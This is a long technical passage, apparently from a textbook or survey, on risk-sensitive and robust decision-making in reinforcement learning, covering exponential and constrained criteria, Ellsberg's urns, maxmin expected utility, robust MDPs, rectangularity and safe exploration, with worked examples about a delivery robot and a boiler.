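$$V(s)=\min_a\Big\{c(s,a)+\frac{\gamma}{\theta}\log\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{\theta V(s')}\Big\}.$$

Coraluppi and Marcus attribute this version to Porteus. Its disadvantage is that the resulting policy does not, in general, minimise the expected value of any function of the total cost, so it is harder to say what the owner is trying to achieve over the whole period.

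A simpler remedy is to stop discounting. *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that interest and inflation justify discounting in finance, but that these reasons don't apply to many tasks in robotics and games. These tasks have terminal states, such as reaching a goal or crashing, so the total cost can be finite without a discount factor. Work on this total-reward criterion commonly assumes that every policy eventually reaches a terminal state. Without discounting, $\theta$ has the same effect at every step, so the decision-maker no longer has a reason to change the rule just because time has passed.

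For the robot three moves from its charger, where each attempt costs 1 and fails with probability 0.01, the expected total cost of driving is 3.03. The exponential score is 3.05 at $\theta=1$ and 3.58 at $\theta=4$. Staying put costs an infinite amount, so driving is clearly better. But once $\theta$ exceeds about 4.6, the score for driving is infinite too, because $e^{\theta C}$ grows faster with each extra failure than the probability shrinks. Both options then score the same, and the criterion gives the robot no reason to move. In undiscounted problems, therefore, a designer cannot raise $\theta$ indefinitely without meeting the same difficulty as with the minimax criterion.

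### Limits on the chance of an error

All these criteria combine ordinary expenses and disasters into one total. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, treat them separately. Their example is a chemical plant that may explode if the temperature or pressure gets too high. The goal is to maximise the plant's yield, but they think it inappropriate to subtract a penalty for an explosion from the yield when lives are at stake. They mark the dangerous conditions as *error states* and define the risk of a policy as the probability of ever reaching one. The designer picks a limit $\omega$, and the learner searches for the policy with the best yield among those whose risk is at most $\omega$.

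Worst-case criteria may not help in a problem with error states. In a grid world that Geibel and Wysotzki studied, every policy has the same worst outcome. Variance doesn't help there either, because a policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible has no higher variance than one that heads for the goal.

A designer who instead attaches a large penalty to error states and minimises the expected cost does not know in advance how much risk a given penalty leads to. When the delivery robot chooses between the icy bridge (cost 1, with a 0.01 chance of a slide) and the detour (cost 10), a penalty of 800 for a slide keeps it on the bridge, and a penalty of 1,000 sends it on the detour. Geibel and Wysotzki automated the search for a suitable weighting with an algorithm that starts with a low weight on the ordinary objective relative to the risk, then raises that weight until the risk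 exceeds the limit. They applied it to a feed tank upstream of a distillation column, where the outflow had to stay close to a target while the tank's level and the concentrations in it stayed within permitted ranges.

They call the algorithm heuristic, and a third route for the robot shows one reason why. Suppose a side road costs 8 and has a 0.004 chance of a slide. With a limit of 0.005, it is the lowest-cost permitted route. But no penalty makes it the best choice, because it beats the detour only if the penalty is below 500 and the bridge only if the penalty is above about 1,170. An algorithm that varies the weight will therefore choose the detour.

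Randomising can do better still, unlike in the method that caps the worst cost. If the robot tosses a coin to choose between the bridge and the detour, its chance of a slide is 0.005 and its average cost, leaving out the tow, is 5.5. But the chance is 0.005 only before the toss. If the robot then takes the bridge, it faces the full risk of 0.01, and someone who considers 0.005 the highest acceptable risk for a trip might reasonably object.

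A limit on the probability of *ever* reaching an error state also means that each risk taken leaves less room for later ones. If a boiler failure counts as an error and the limit is 0.05, the owner can skip five services, for a total risk of 0.049, but not six. If later costs are discounted, skipping the first five is best because early savings count the most. The owner then takes all the permitted risk early and none afterwards, which may not be what the person who set the limit intended.

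Other constrained criteria limit an expected quantity, such as average damage. García and Fernández describe how a designer can replace each constraint with a weighted term in the objective. They also cite a deployed system by Abe and colleagues for collecting taxes in New York State, whose constraints included legal requirements and limits on staff and other resources. García and Fernández see a general weakness in constrained criteria, which is that the threshold can easily be too strict or too lax.

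A limit on expected damage offers little protection against rare disasters. The delivery robot's tow costs 50, so the bridge causes expected damage of 0.5 per trip. A limit of 0.5 permits the bridge, but it also permits a route that does 0.5 of damage to the paint on every trip and a route with a one-in-a-million chance of doing 500,000 of damage.

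## Guarding against the worst model rather than the worst outcome

The criteria between the average and the worst case use the probability of each outcome, such as the delivery robot's 0.01 chance of a slide, which was given. When these probabilities are unknown, a decision-maker can list the ones that seem possible, work out each action's expected cost under each of them, and choose the action whose highest expected cost is lowest. Many people seem to choose in roughly this way.

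### Ellsberg's urns

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, asked people to imagine two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. One urn holds 50 of each colour, and the mix in the other is unknown. A player picks an urn and a colour, and wins $100 if a ball drawn at random from that urn has that colour. Many people do not care which colour they bet on, but for either colour they prefer the urn with known contents.

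If failing to win has a cost of 100, a bet on the known urn has an expected cost of 50. If a player gives black a probability of $q$ in the unknown urn, a bet on black costs $100(1-q)$ on average and a bet on red costs $100q$. These add up to 100, so no value of $q$ makes both bets worse than the known urn. The minimax criterion does not explain the preference for the known urn either, because every bet has a worst cost of 100. But a player who thinks $q$ could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and judges each bet by the worst of those values, gives both bets on the unknown urn a cost of 60.

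A second experiment uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions.

| Winning colours | Expected cost | Highest expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Black | 33.3 to 100 | 100 |
| Red or yellow | 0 to 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Black or yellow | 33.3 | 33.3 |

Most people choose red over black, but black or yellow over red or yellow. This violates the second of Savage's premises, because the two pairs of bets differ only in what happens if the ball is yellow, and in that case both bets in a pair have the same result. The last column reproduces the pattern. There are exactly 60 black and yellow balls in total, so adding yellow to a bet on black removes the uncertainty about the odds, while adding it to a bet on red creates some. Savage violated his own axioms when Ellsberg tried the bets on him.

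Ellsberg concluded that people in this position act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply, though they do not actually expect the worst. His rule takes a weighted average of the expected cost under the best estimate and the highest expected cost under any probability that seems possible. With a weight of 0.8 on an estimate of 50 and 0.2 on a worst case of 100, the unknown urn scores 60. This is the same as taking the worst case over probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6, so his rule amounts to guarding against the worst model in a smaller set.

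Not everyone avoids the unknown urn, and researchers disagree about the size of the effect. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve looked for the probability of drawing red at which subjects were indifferent between red and an uncertain colour. The assumption that subjects treat the unknown colours as equally likely predicted their answers better than the rival theories did, and ambiguity aversion was only a secondary effect. The popularity of Ellsberg's choices is therefore not enough to justify the worst-model criterion as a rule for choosing well.

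### The maxmin theorem

The usual axioms for expected cost include *independence*. If a person prefers option $f$ to option $g$, they should also prefer a coin toss between $f$ and any third option $h$ to a coin toss between $g$ and $h$. The unknown urn shows why someone who distrusts probabilities might reject this axiom. Bets on black and on red are equally good, at a cost of 60 each. But a player who tosses a coin to decide which colour to bet on wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains, so the coin toss costs only 50, although independence requires it to be exactly as good as either bet.

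In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (working paper 1986, journal article 1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler keep independence only when $h$ has the same result in every state. Mixing an option with a fixed result reduces its risks proportionally but cannot offset them. They add *uncertainty aversion* (Milnor's convexity axiom), which requires a mixture of two equally good options to be at least as good as either. The other conditions are ordering, continuity and monotonicity. Monotonicity requires that an option with results at least as good in every state be at least as good overall.

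Anyone whose preferences satisfy these conditions, and only such a person, ranks options as if by

$$\min_a\;\max_{P\in\mathcal P}\;\sum_\omega P(\omega)\,c(a,\omega)$$

for some scale of costs and some closed, convex set $\mathcal P$ of probability distributions. In payoffs, the rule maximises the minimum expected utility, hence the name "maxmin". The set is unique unless the person is indifferent between all options.

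The proof derives the probabilities in much the same way as Witsenhausen derives support functions from a set. Let $I(c)$ be the certain cost that the person considers as good as an option with costs $c$ in the various states. The weakened independence axiom implies that doubling every cost doubles $I$, and that adding 5 to every cost adds 5 to $I$. Uncertainty aversion then gives $I(c+d)\le I(c)+I(d)$, since the costs of two options may offset each other. For a function with these properties, there is a plane at every $c$ that touches the graph there and never rises above it. Monotonicity makes the plane's coefficients non-negative, and the rule about adding constants makes them sum to 1, so they are probabilities. $\mathcal P$ is the set of these probabilities, and $I$ is its support function.

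Gilboa and Schmeidler offer two interpretations of the set of distributions. It can represent the beliefs of someone who has too little information to settle on one distribution, or it can contain the distributions that are possible in a statistical problem, in which case the axioms lead to Wald's criterion. Neither interpretation determines which set is reasonable. For the unknown urn, the axioms allow a person to consider only probabilities from 0.49 to 0.51 or all probabilities from 0 to 1.

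Suppose the boiler's probability of failure could be anything from 0 to $p$. The highest expected cost of skipping the service is then $100p$, and servicing costs 10.

| Possible failure probabilities | Highest expected cost of skipping | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 only | 1 | Skip |
| 0 to 0.05 | 5 | Skip |
| 0 to 0.1 | 10 | Tie |
| 0 to 0.2 | 20 | Service |
| 0 to 1 | 100 | Service |

The rule is the expected-cost criterion when the set contains a single model and the minimax criterion when it contains all distributions. Between the two, a slightly larger set changes the cost only slightly, whereas under the minimax criterion the cost jumps as soon as a failure becomes possible. The lower end of the range has no effect, so an owner who thinks the probability of failure is between 0 and 0.2 makes the same choice as one who is sure it is 0.2.

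### Paying not to know

Suppose a player can bet that a fair coin and a ball from the unknown urn will match, where heads matches black and tails matches red. Losing costs 100. Because the coin is fair, the expected cost is 50 whatever the urn contains, and the player prefers the bet to paying 55 for certain. Now suppose the player sees the coin first. After heads, the player wins only if the ball is black, so the highest expected cost is 60 and the player pays the 55 instead. The same happens after tails. A player who foresees this would pay up to 5 not to look at the coin.

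Al-Najjar and Weinstein's main complaint in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009) is about such behaviour. They argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept aversion to information and sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs, which most economists would call absurd. The three-colour urn raises a related difficulty. If the player learns that the ball is not yellow, both of Ellsberg's choices become a choice between red and black. A player who keeps to the original plans then chooses red if yellow would have won nothing and black if yellow would have won, even though the ball cannot be yellow.

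Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replied that these implications come from basic trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. This seems right for the coin. The player doesn't have to refuse the information, since they could look at the coin and still keep the bet. But by their own criterion, keeping the bet would now be worse than paying 55. Someone with a single probability never faces this conflict, so the objection identifies a real drawback of using a set of probabilities.

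### Robust Markov decision processes

The conflict matters for machines because dynamic programming works backwards from the decisions the controller will make later, with the information it will have then. A *robust MDP* is an MDP in which each state $s$ and action $a$ has a set $\mathcal P(s,a)$ of possible transition probabilities. Satia and Lave studied such models in 1973. In 2005, Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui gave the general theory that most later work uses.

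At the final decision, the worst distribution for an action is the one in its set with the highest expected cost. One step earlier, each possible next state already has a known value $V$, which is the lowest expected cost that the decision-maker can guarantee from there. If nature's choice of distribution now places no restriction on its later choices, the decision-maker can use these values as they stand. Repeating the argument for an endless, discounted future gives

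$$V(s)=\min_a\;\max_{P\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'}P(s')\big[c(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

Heger's dynamic programming is the special case in which $\mathcal P(s,a)$ contains every distribution over the possible next states. Taking the highest of several averages is a non-expansion, so by Littman and Szepesvári's argument the equation has exactly one solution when $\gamma < 1$.

In *Robust Q-Learning for Finite Ambiguity Sets*, Decker and Sester (2024) prove a version of this equation for finite sets of distributions, where nature may use a different distribution at every step. If the decision rule is fixed and depends only on the present state, changing the distribution between visits to a state cannot raise the worst-case expected cost, because the same distribution achieves the maximum on every visit. If the boiler's failure probability can be anything up to 0.05 and may vary from year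 to year, the worst model is 0.05 every year. Under that model, with $\gamma=0.9$, never servicing has an expected cost of 50, compared with 100 for servicing every year.

### Rectangularity

The derivation assumed that nature may choose the worst probabilities separately at each state, a condition called *rectangularity*. In practice, one unknown quantity often affects many states. Suppose a boat has to sail north across a lake and then south again, and a headwind on either leg costs 10. On each leg the wind blows from the north with probability $p$ and otherwise from the south. The value of $p$ is unknown but lies between 0.2 and 0.8.

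The northward leg has an expected cost of $10p$ and the southward leg $10(1-p)$, so the round trip costs 10 on average whatever $p$ is. The recursion uses the worst $p$ for each leg separately, 0.8 for the first and 0.2 for the second, which gives $8+8=16$. If a lorry could do the round trip for 12, a planner using the recursion would choose the lorry, although sailing is cheaper on average for every possible $p$. The condition is called rectangularity because of the shape formed by the possible pairs of probabilities. When $p$ must be the same on both legs, the pairs lie on a diagonal line from (0.2, 0.2) to (0.8, 0.8), whereas rectangularity allows every pair in the square with that diagonal.

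A non-rectangular set causes the same trouble over time as the coin. Suppose a lorry could also bring the boat back for 5. Before departure, sailing both ways has an expected cost of 10, while sailing out and returning by lorry has an expected cost of $10p+5$, which could be 13, so the captain plans to sail back. On arrival, only the cost of the return matters. One crossing has not ruled out any value of $p$, so sailing back could have an expected cost of 8, and the captain takes the lorry for 5 instead.

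In 2003, the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed that rectangularity removes such reversals, if the decision-maker updates every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule. The set must contain every combination of a possible distribution for the next step with possible distributions for what follows. On the lake, the two plans then cost 16 and 13, so the captain plans from the start to use the lorry and does so. In the coin example, the composition of the urn could depend on how the coin lands, so the bet costs 60 even before the toss. The player pays 55 at once, and looking at the coin does no harm. In both cases the decision-maker becomes consistent by giving up a hedge that was worth having. (Conditional value-at-risk led to a reversal after the storm because the set of models behind it is not rectangular.)

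The loss can be much larger in Ho's problem than on the lake. If the unknown number can change at every step, the controller may have no finite guarantee.

Decker and Sester use the strict form of the condition, $(s,a)$-rectangularity, in which nature chooses a model separately for each state and action. In a weaker form, nature chooses separately for each state, but all actions in a state share one model. Suppose one action costs $10p$ and another $10(1-p)$, with $p$ again between 0.2 and 0.8. Under the strict form, each action has a worst-case cost of 8, and so does any mixture of them. Under the weaker form, choosing by coin toss costs 5 on average for every $p$, so the best policy may have to randomise, just as tossing a coin to choose between black and red protected the player against the unknown urn.

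Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed in 2013 that without such a condition, even finding the worst-case cost of a given policy is NP-hard for general sets of models, so no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time. If the set is a short list of complete models, evaluating a fixed policy is easy, because one can calculate its expected cost under each model in turn. Finding the best policy is still difficult, because the right action in one state depends on which models give high costs in the other states.

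The lecture slides *Bayes-adaptive MDPs* nevertheless recommend such lists, because they preserve the connections between transitions and make the resulting behaviour less conservative. Their example is a vehicle in water where there may be no current or an unknown current in one of four directions. A rectangular set would allow a current that opposes every move. With five complete models, there is only one current, and the vehicle can find out which. If it tries to move north and stays where it is, the current must run south. A compromise, *$n$-step rectangularity*, keeps the connections within blocks of $n$ steps and drops them between blocks. For two successive round trips on the lake, blocks of two legs give the correct total of 20, compared with 32 for separate legs.

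### Sets built around a best estimate

Designers often have one estimated model and want protection against models close to it. Tzortzis, Charalambous and Charalambous (2014), in *Dynamic Programming Subject to Total Variation Distance Ambiguity*, measure closeness by the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Moving probability from one outcome to another changes this sum by twice the amount moved, so within a radius of $R$ nature can move at most $R/2$. The worst choice moves it from the lowest-cost outcome to the highest-cost one. Their recursion therefore adds

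$$\frac{R}{2}\Big(\max_{s'}V(s')-\min_{s'}V(s')\Big)$$

to the ordinary expected future cost, leaving discounting aside. The formula is exact as long as the lowest-cost states have that much probability to give up.

If the boiler's estimated chance of failure is 0.01 and $R=0.1$, the true chance can be as high as 0.06, and skipping the service then has an expected cost of 6. If servicing still rules out a failure, the owner should service the boiler once $R$ exceeds 0.18. But if the same radius of 0.1 applies to both actions, a serviced boiler may also fail with probability 0.05. Servicing then has an expected cost of 15, which is 9 more than skipping, the same difference as without any uncertainty. A uniform radius adds the same amount to the cost of both actions, so it raises the predicted cost without making the owner more careful. To change the decision, the designer has to specify which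 probabilities are better known than others.

Another common measure is relative entropy, $D(\nu\|\mu)=\sum\nu\log(\nu/\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the estimated model and $\nu$ the alternative. It is infinite if $\nu$ allows an outcome that $\mu$ rules out, so a set based on it can never add a forgotten disaster. The sets of Tzortzis and colleagues can, if the disaster is on the list of states. The advantage of relative entropy is a mathematical identity that Petersen (2006), in *Minimax LQG Control*, uses to solve control problems with linear equations, quadratic costs and normally distributed noise. With a penalty of $1/\theta$ per unit of entropy, it reads

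$$\max_{\nu}\Big\{\mathbb E_\nu[C]-\frac1\theta D(\nu\|\mu)\Big\}=\frac1\theta\log\mathbb E_\mu\big[e^{\theta C}\big].$$

The right-hand side is the exponential criterion, so exaggerating high costs under a trusted model leads to the same choices as guarding against other models and penalizing each for its distance from the estimate. The worst model's probabilities are the estimated ones multiplied by $e^{\theta C}$ and rescaled to sum to one. In the boiler example, the owner is indifferent at $\theta=0.039$, where the chance of failure under the worst model is about one in three. Skipping the service then has an expected cost of about 33, and subtracting the penalty of about 23 leaves 10, the price of a service.

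Petersen also shows that shifting the mean of standard normal noise by a vector $w$ gives a relative entropy of $\tfrac12|w|^2$, half the energy of the shift. Penalizing relative entropy then penalizes these disturbances by their energy, as in Carter's problem and H-infinity control. In his main problem, the designer limits the entropy instead of penalizing it. The limit grows with the size of the state and the control because errors from neglected dynamics do too. A multiplier converts the limit into a penalty, and the designer looks for the multiplier that gives the lowest guaranteed cost.

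The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought the penalised form into economics, for example to study how a central bank should act if it does not fully trust its model. They also proposed choosing $\theta$ so that the available data could not easily distinguish the worst model from the estimate. An owner with ten trouble-free winters on record would therefore reject $\theta=0.039$ as too cautious, because its worst model puts the chance of failure at one in three, and ten such winters would then have a probability of only about 2 per cent.

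### Robust Q-learning

Q̂-learning can find the worst outcome from experience, because the worst transition eventually occurs. A learner can't find the worst model this way, because its experience comes only from the actual system. If that system fails with probability 0.01, the learner will never observe what would have happened at 0.05, however long it runs. Robust learning algorithms must therefore be given the set of models, or a rule for constructing it.

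Decker and Sester's algorithm starts with a finite list of models. At each step it finds the model that gives the chosen action the highest expected cost under the current value table. It then draws the next state from that model and applies the ordinary Q-learning update. The values converge to the solution of the robust recursion under the usual conditions on learning rates. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of models. Because the algorithm samples from hypothetical models, it plans in simulation rather than learning from experience in the real system.

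Earlier algorithms of this kind used all models within some distance of an estimate. Decker and Sester use a list of models instead, and compare the two approaches in a game where a player sees how many of ten coins landed heads and may bet that the next throw will have more, or fewer. A correct bet wins 1 and any other result loses 1. One of their lists contains a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. With the earlier approach, the smallest set that includes both is a ball around the fair coin, which also includes a coin that lands heads with probability 0.4.

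In a single throw after a result of four heads, a bet on more heads wins with probability 0.62 if the coin is fair and 0.83 if it favours heads, so a player with the short list should bet. The ball also includes a coin that favours tails, for which the chance of winning is 0.37, so a player using the ball should not bet. If the player has good reason to think that the coin cannot favour tails, using the ball means turning down a good bet because of a case they had no reason to fear.

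### Training against an adversary

For robots with many joints, calculating the worst model at every state is impractical, so researchers have instead computed or trained an opponent alongside the controller. In 2002, Morimoto and Atkeson, in *Minimax Differential Dynamic Programming*, planned the gait of a simulated two-legged robot 0.4 metres tall. Their method improves a planned path and a feedback rule around it, while an imagined disturbance pushes on the joints and is penalized for the energy it uses. They then added friction that none of the controllers had been designed for.

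| Controller | Effort without friction | Steps before falling, high friction |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned | 7.50 | 49 |
| Planned without a disturbance | 3.54 | 24 |
| Planned against a disturbance | 3.86 | more than 1,000 |

Effort is the average squared torque, in hundredths. Protection raised the effort by 9 per cent in good conditions. At a third of the friction, all three controllers kept walking. With high friction, the robust controller needed an effort of 17.1. It stayed upright, so it could collect data on the friction, and a new plan based on those data reduced the effort to 11.3. Morimoto and Atkeson concluded that a robust controller that does not learn wastes energy when its model is wrong.

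In 2017, Pinto and colleagues replaced the planned disturbance with a second neural network, which learned to push a simulated robot off balance while the first learned to resist. Such training can produce sturdy policies, but it gives no guarantee like that of the robust recursion. Both the planning method and the networks improve by small local changes, and Witsenhausen had warned that local tests can miss the minimax solution, so a damaging push may exist even if the adversary hasn't found one.

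### Who chooses the set

The decision depends on the set of models, much as it depends on a probability under the expected-cost criterion, so someone has to justify the set. A firm that sells boiler services has an interest in a range that goes above 0.1, while an owner who is short of money has an interest in one that does not. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem cannot show which range is right, because it derives the set from the chooser's preferences.

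Mathematical convenience also shapes the set of models. Petersen notes that engineers often enlarge the class of uncertainties to get a problem they can solve, at the risk of a conservative design. Rectangularity is a clear example, since it lets the wind on the lake depend on which way the boat is going. The designer allows this implausible dependence only because the recursion requires it.

Data provide the most defensible limit. Suppose the owner of an experimental heating system has records of $n$ winters without a failure. At 95 per cent confidence, the highest failure probability $p$ consistent with the record satisfies $(1-p)^n=0.05$. The owner can skip the service once $p$ is below 0.1.

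| Confidence level | Trouble-free winters needed |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 7 |
| 95 per cent | 29 |
| 99 per cent | 44 |
| 99.9 per cent | 66 |

The set now shrinks as evidence accumulates, whereas under the minimax criterion no number of good winters would be enough. But the owner still has to pick the confidence level, because the data do not determine it. Between 7 and 66 winters, the decision depends on that choice, and a more cautious owner will pick a higher level.

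When the data allow several estimates, Decker and Sester suggest putting all of them on the list. If three methods give failure probabilities of 0.005, 0.02 and 0.15, the owner then services the boiler because of the third, however poor that method is. Leaving out the third estimate requires a judgement about how plausible it is, and the worst-model criterion allows such judgements only when choosing the list.

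Confidence levels are harder to interpret in large problems. In an MDP with 1,000 combinations of state and action, 95 per cent intervals would miss the true value about 50 times. The standard way to be 95 per cent confident that every interval is correct is to set each one at 99.995 per cent. A heating system would then need 94 trouble-free winters instead of 29. The robust recursion then sets every probability that matters to the bad end of its widened interval at once. If the estimates come from separate data, the chance of this being true is far less than one in twenty, so the policy is much more cautious than a reader would expect from the label "95 per cent".

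## Learning about catastrophes without causing them

After enough trouble-free winters, the owner of an experimental heating system may conclude that it rarely fails, but learning this means risking a failure every winter. If the system does fail, the owner learns that it can, but has to pay for the repair. Any learner that starts without a model has the same problem, because it can discover the worst case only by experiencing it.

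Without service, the ordinary boiler fails with probability 0.01 each winter, so an owner who always skips the service waits 100 winters on average for the first cost of 100. The chance of seeing no failure in 100 winters is $0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$. After 100 winters without a failure, an owner using Heger's Q̂-learning rule, which stores the worst cost found so far, would still assign skipping a value of 0. In general, if a disaster has probability $p$ in each trial, the average wait is $1/p$ trials, and the chance that it does not occur in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$.

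| Chance of failure | Average wait for the first failure | Trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 299 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

The owner can afford to learn from a repair bill of 100, but if the first failure is fatal, the owner learns about the danger too late to avoid it.

### The price of finding the worst path

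How much must a learner lose before it knows the worst case? Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, studied this for a problem they call worst path reinforcement learning. The learner goes through $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, always from the same starting state, and looks for the policy with the lowest worst-case total cost. If $W^{\pi}$ is the largest total cost possible under policy $\pi$, and $W^*$ is the lowest such value for any policy, the learner's regret is

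$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(W^{\pi_k}-W^*\big),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy it uses in episode $k$. An owner who skips the service adds $100-10=90$ to the regret every winter, whether or not the boiler fails.

Their algorithm, MaxWP, takes the costs as given. Before every episode, it reruns dynamic programming over the transitions recorded so far. The delivery robot could use this method to avoid the icy bridge after one accident. An incomplete record can make an action look better than it is, but never worse, so the learner keeps choosing an overrated action until the missing transition occurs.

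With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret is at most of the order of

$$\sum_{s,a}\frac{H}{v(s,a)\;p_{\min}(s,a)}\,\log\frac{SA}{\delta}.$$

Here $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $p_{\min}(s,a)$ is the smallest non-zero transition probability after action $a$ in state $s$. $v(s,a)$ is the lowest non-zero probability, over all policies, that an episode includes action $a$ in state $s$.

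The number of episodes does not appear in the bound, so the regret eventually stops growing. The learner needs to know only which transitions can occur, and once it has found them it does not have to keep learning them. Most of the paper concerns a different criterion, which applies conditional value-at-risk to the remaining cost at every step. A learner using that criterion has to keep refining its probability estimates, and its regret grows roughly with $\sqrt K$.

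Total regret can be very large even if it eventually stops growing. The boiler's owner skips the service for 100 winters on average before the first failure, for a total regret of 9,000. If the chance of failure is one in a million, the total regret is 90 million. If the boiler can fail only in a severe frost, which comes one winter in twenty, the first failure takes twenty times longer to arrive. Regret also grows in the mild winters, because the worst path under the owner's policy always includes a frost. Du and colleagues proved a lower bound with the same factors, $1/(v\,p_{\min})$, so no algorithm can avoid this dependence in general.

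Low regret in this sense also doesn't mean that the learner avoids disasters. MaxWP stops skipping the service because the boiler has failed.

The theory also has no rule for when to stop exploring, and neither did Ameloot's A-learning. Du and colleagues left that problem for future work. An engineer who knew that every possible transition had a probability of at least 0.01 could try an action 299 times and have at most a 5 per cent chance of missing any given one. But the engineer would have to learn that minimum from a source other than the trials.

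### Why the learner needs outside information

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell" in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). A learner has two untried actions. One leads to a good state and the other to a bad state, and both are permanent. Nothing in the learner's experience distinguishes the actions, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result.

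Most theories of reinforcement learning avoid this problem by assuming that the learner can recover from any error. Du and colleagues do so by returning the learner to the starting state after each episode. Other theories compare the learner with a good policy only from the learner's present state on. A learner that has entered Hell meets that standard whatever it does, because every action there is equally bad. If errors can be permanent, the learner needs a way to find out about them without making them.

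### Bounds known in advance

Suppose a driverless car takes a bend at 30 kilometres per hour and drifts 0.2 metres from the centre of its lane. It stays in the lane as long as the drift is at most 1 metre. If engineers know that each extra kilometre per hour adds at most 0.05 metres, they can conclude that any speed up to 46 is safe. A trial at 46 might show a drift of 0.4 metres, which would extend the range they know is safe to 58. The car can therefore learn about higher speeds without leaving its lane.

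The 0.05 is a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how quickly one quantity can change with another. Raphael Fonteneau and colleagues used such constants for what they called min max generalization. For deterministic systems, they looked for the action sequence with the best worst-case result over every system that fits both the recorded transitions and the constants.

The speeds that a trial establishes as safe depend on the constant. If it were 0.5 instead of 0.05, the first trial would establish safety only up to 31.6 kilometres per hour. Trials can prove that a constant is too low but not that it is high enough, since the tyres might lose their grip at a speed between two tested ones. The engineers therefore have to get the constant from physics or from experience with similar cars.

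Knowledge can also take the form of a set of models that contains the true one. Van Hulst, Heemels and Antunes (2025), in *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Bounded Uncertainty Models*, use such a set to calculate a lower bound $\underline Q(s,a)$ and an upper bound $\overline Q(s,a)$ on the expected cost of each action, assuming the best later choices. An action cannot be optimal if

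$$\underline Q(s,a)>\min_b \overline Q(s,b),$$

because some other action costs less even under its worst model. For a single winter, the boiler's owner could reason as follows.

| Possible failure probabilities | Expected cost of skipping | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 5 | Skip |
| 0.05 to 0.2 | 5 to 20 | Undecided |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 20 to 50 | Service |

In the last row, the owner can rule out skipping without ever having a failure.

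Van Hulst and colleagues designed the method to make learning faster, and it does not make exploration safe. Their exploration rule favours uncertain actions that might turn out better than the action with the best guarantee. In the middle row, the owner already knows the cost of servicing, so the rule gives that action no weight and the owner always skips servicing when exploring. An owner who cared about safety could instead use the same bounds to allow only actions with an upper bound of at most 10. That owner would service the boiler every year and never learn whether skipping was cheaper.

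One of their tests was Frozen Lake, a simulated grid of slippery ice with obstacles and a goal. The learner was given the layout but not the probabilities of slipping. Over 100 runs, it found a good policy faster and more consistently than a learner that explored at random. The only penalty for a failed crossing was the missed reward, so the test provides no evidence about disasters. In another test, the learner balanced a pole on a cart when one of the masses was unknown. For each transition, the researchers kept only the lowest and highest probability over all possible masses. This simplifies the calculation but, like other rectangular sets, does not account for the mass being the same in every transition.

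They also combine the bounds with observed data, which speeds up learning further. But the combined bounds may be wrong until the learner has enough data, and they no longer guarantee that a rejected action is bad. A safety engineer would also need to keep the original bounds.

### Learning from other people's failures

The insurer with 10,000 unserviced boilers sees failures every winter, so its customers can learn what a failure costs without waiting a century to have one. People learn about most dangers this way. It requires only that somebody has already had the accident and that the new case is similar enough.

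The difficult part is deciding which situations are similar. After hitting one wall, Ameloot's robot generalised too broadly and refused to drive towards anything. A robot that generalised too narrowly would have to hit each wall once to learn to avoid it.

Even a perfect measure of similarity doesn't help against a kind of failure that nobody has seen. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make the related objection that robust MDP methods assume fairly accurate transition probabilities for all states, which a learner can get only by visiting the failure states it should avoid.

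### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter propose an agent that can hand over a decision to a *mentor*, either a human or an existing policy known to be safe. The mentor does not have to watch for danger. Cohen and Hutter point out that a supervisor may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never carry it out themselves.

The theory uses rewards between 0 and 1, and subtracting a reward from 1 gives a cost. The agent multiplies the discounted total by $1-\gamma$ so that it also lies between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent does the following.

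1. It updates its beliefs about a list of world-models by Bayes' rule. Each model gives probabilities for the next observation and cost based on the entire history, so the rules of the world may change over time.
2. It takes the models in order of belief, starting with the most probable, until their combined belief exceeds a number $\beta$.
3. It finds the policy whose highest expected cost under these models is lowest.
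4. It decides whether to follow that policy or let the mentor act.

Suppose the agent has four models and two plans, a shortcut and the usual route.

| Model | Belief | Cost of the shortcut | Cost of the usual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

With $\beta=0.95$, the pessimistic agent considers the first three models, because the first two have a combined belief of only 0.90 and the third raises it to 0.98. The worst cost is 0.9 for the shortcut and 0.4 for the usual route, so the agent takes the usual route. An agent that minimised expected cost would take the shortcut, whose expected cost is about 0.20, compared with 0.32 for the usual route. With $\beta=0.8$, the pessimistic agent considers only the first two models and also takes the shortcut.

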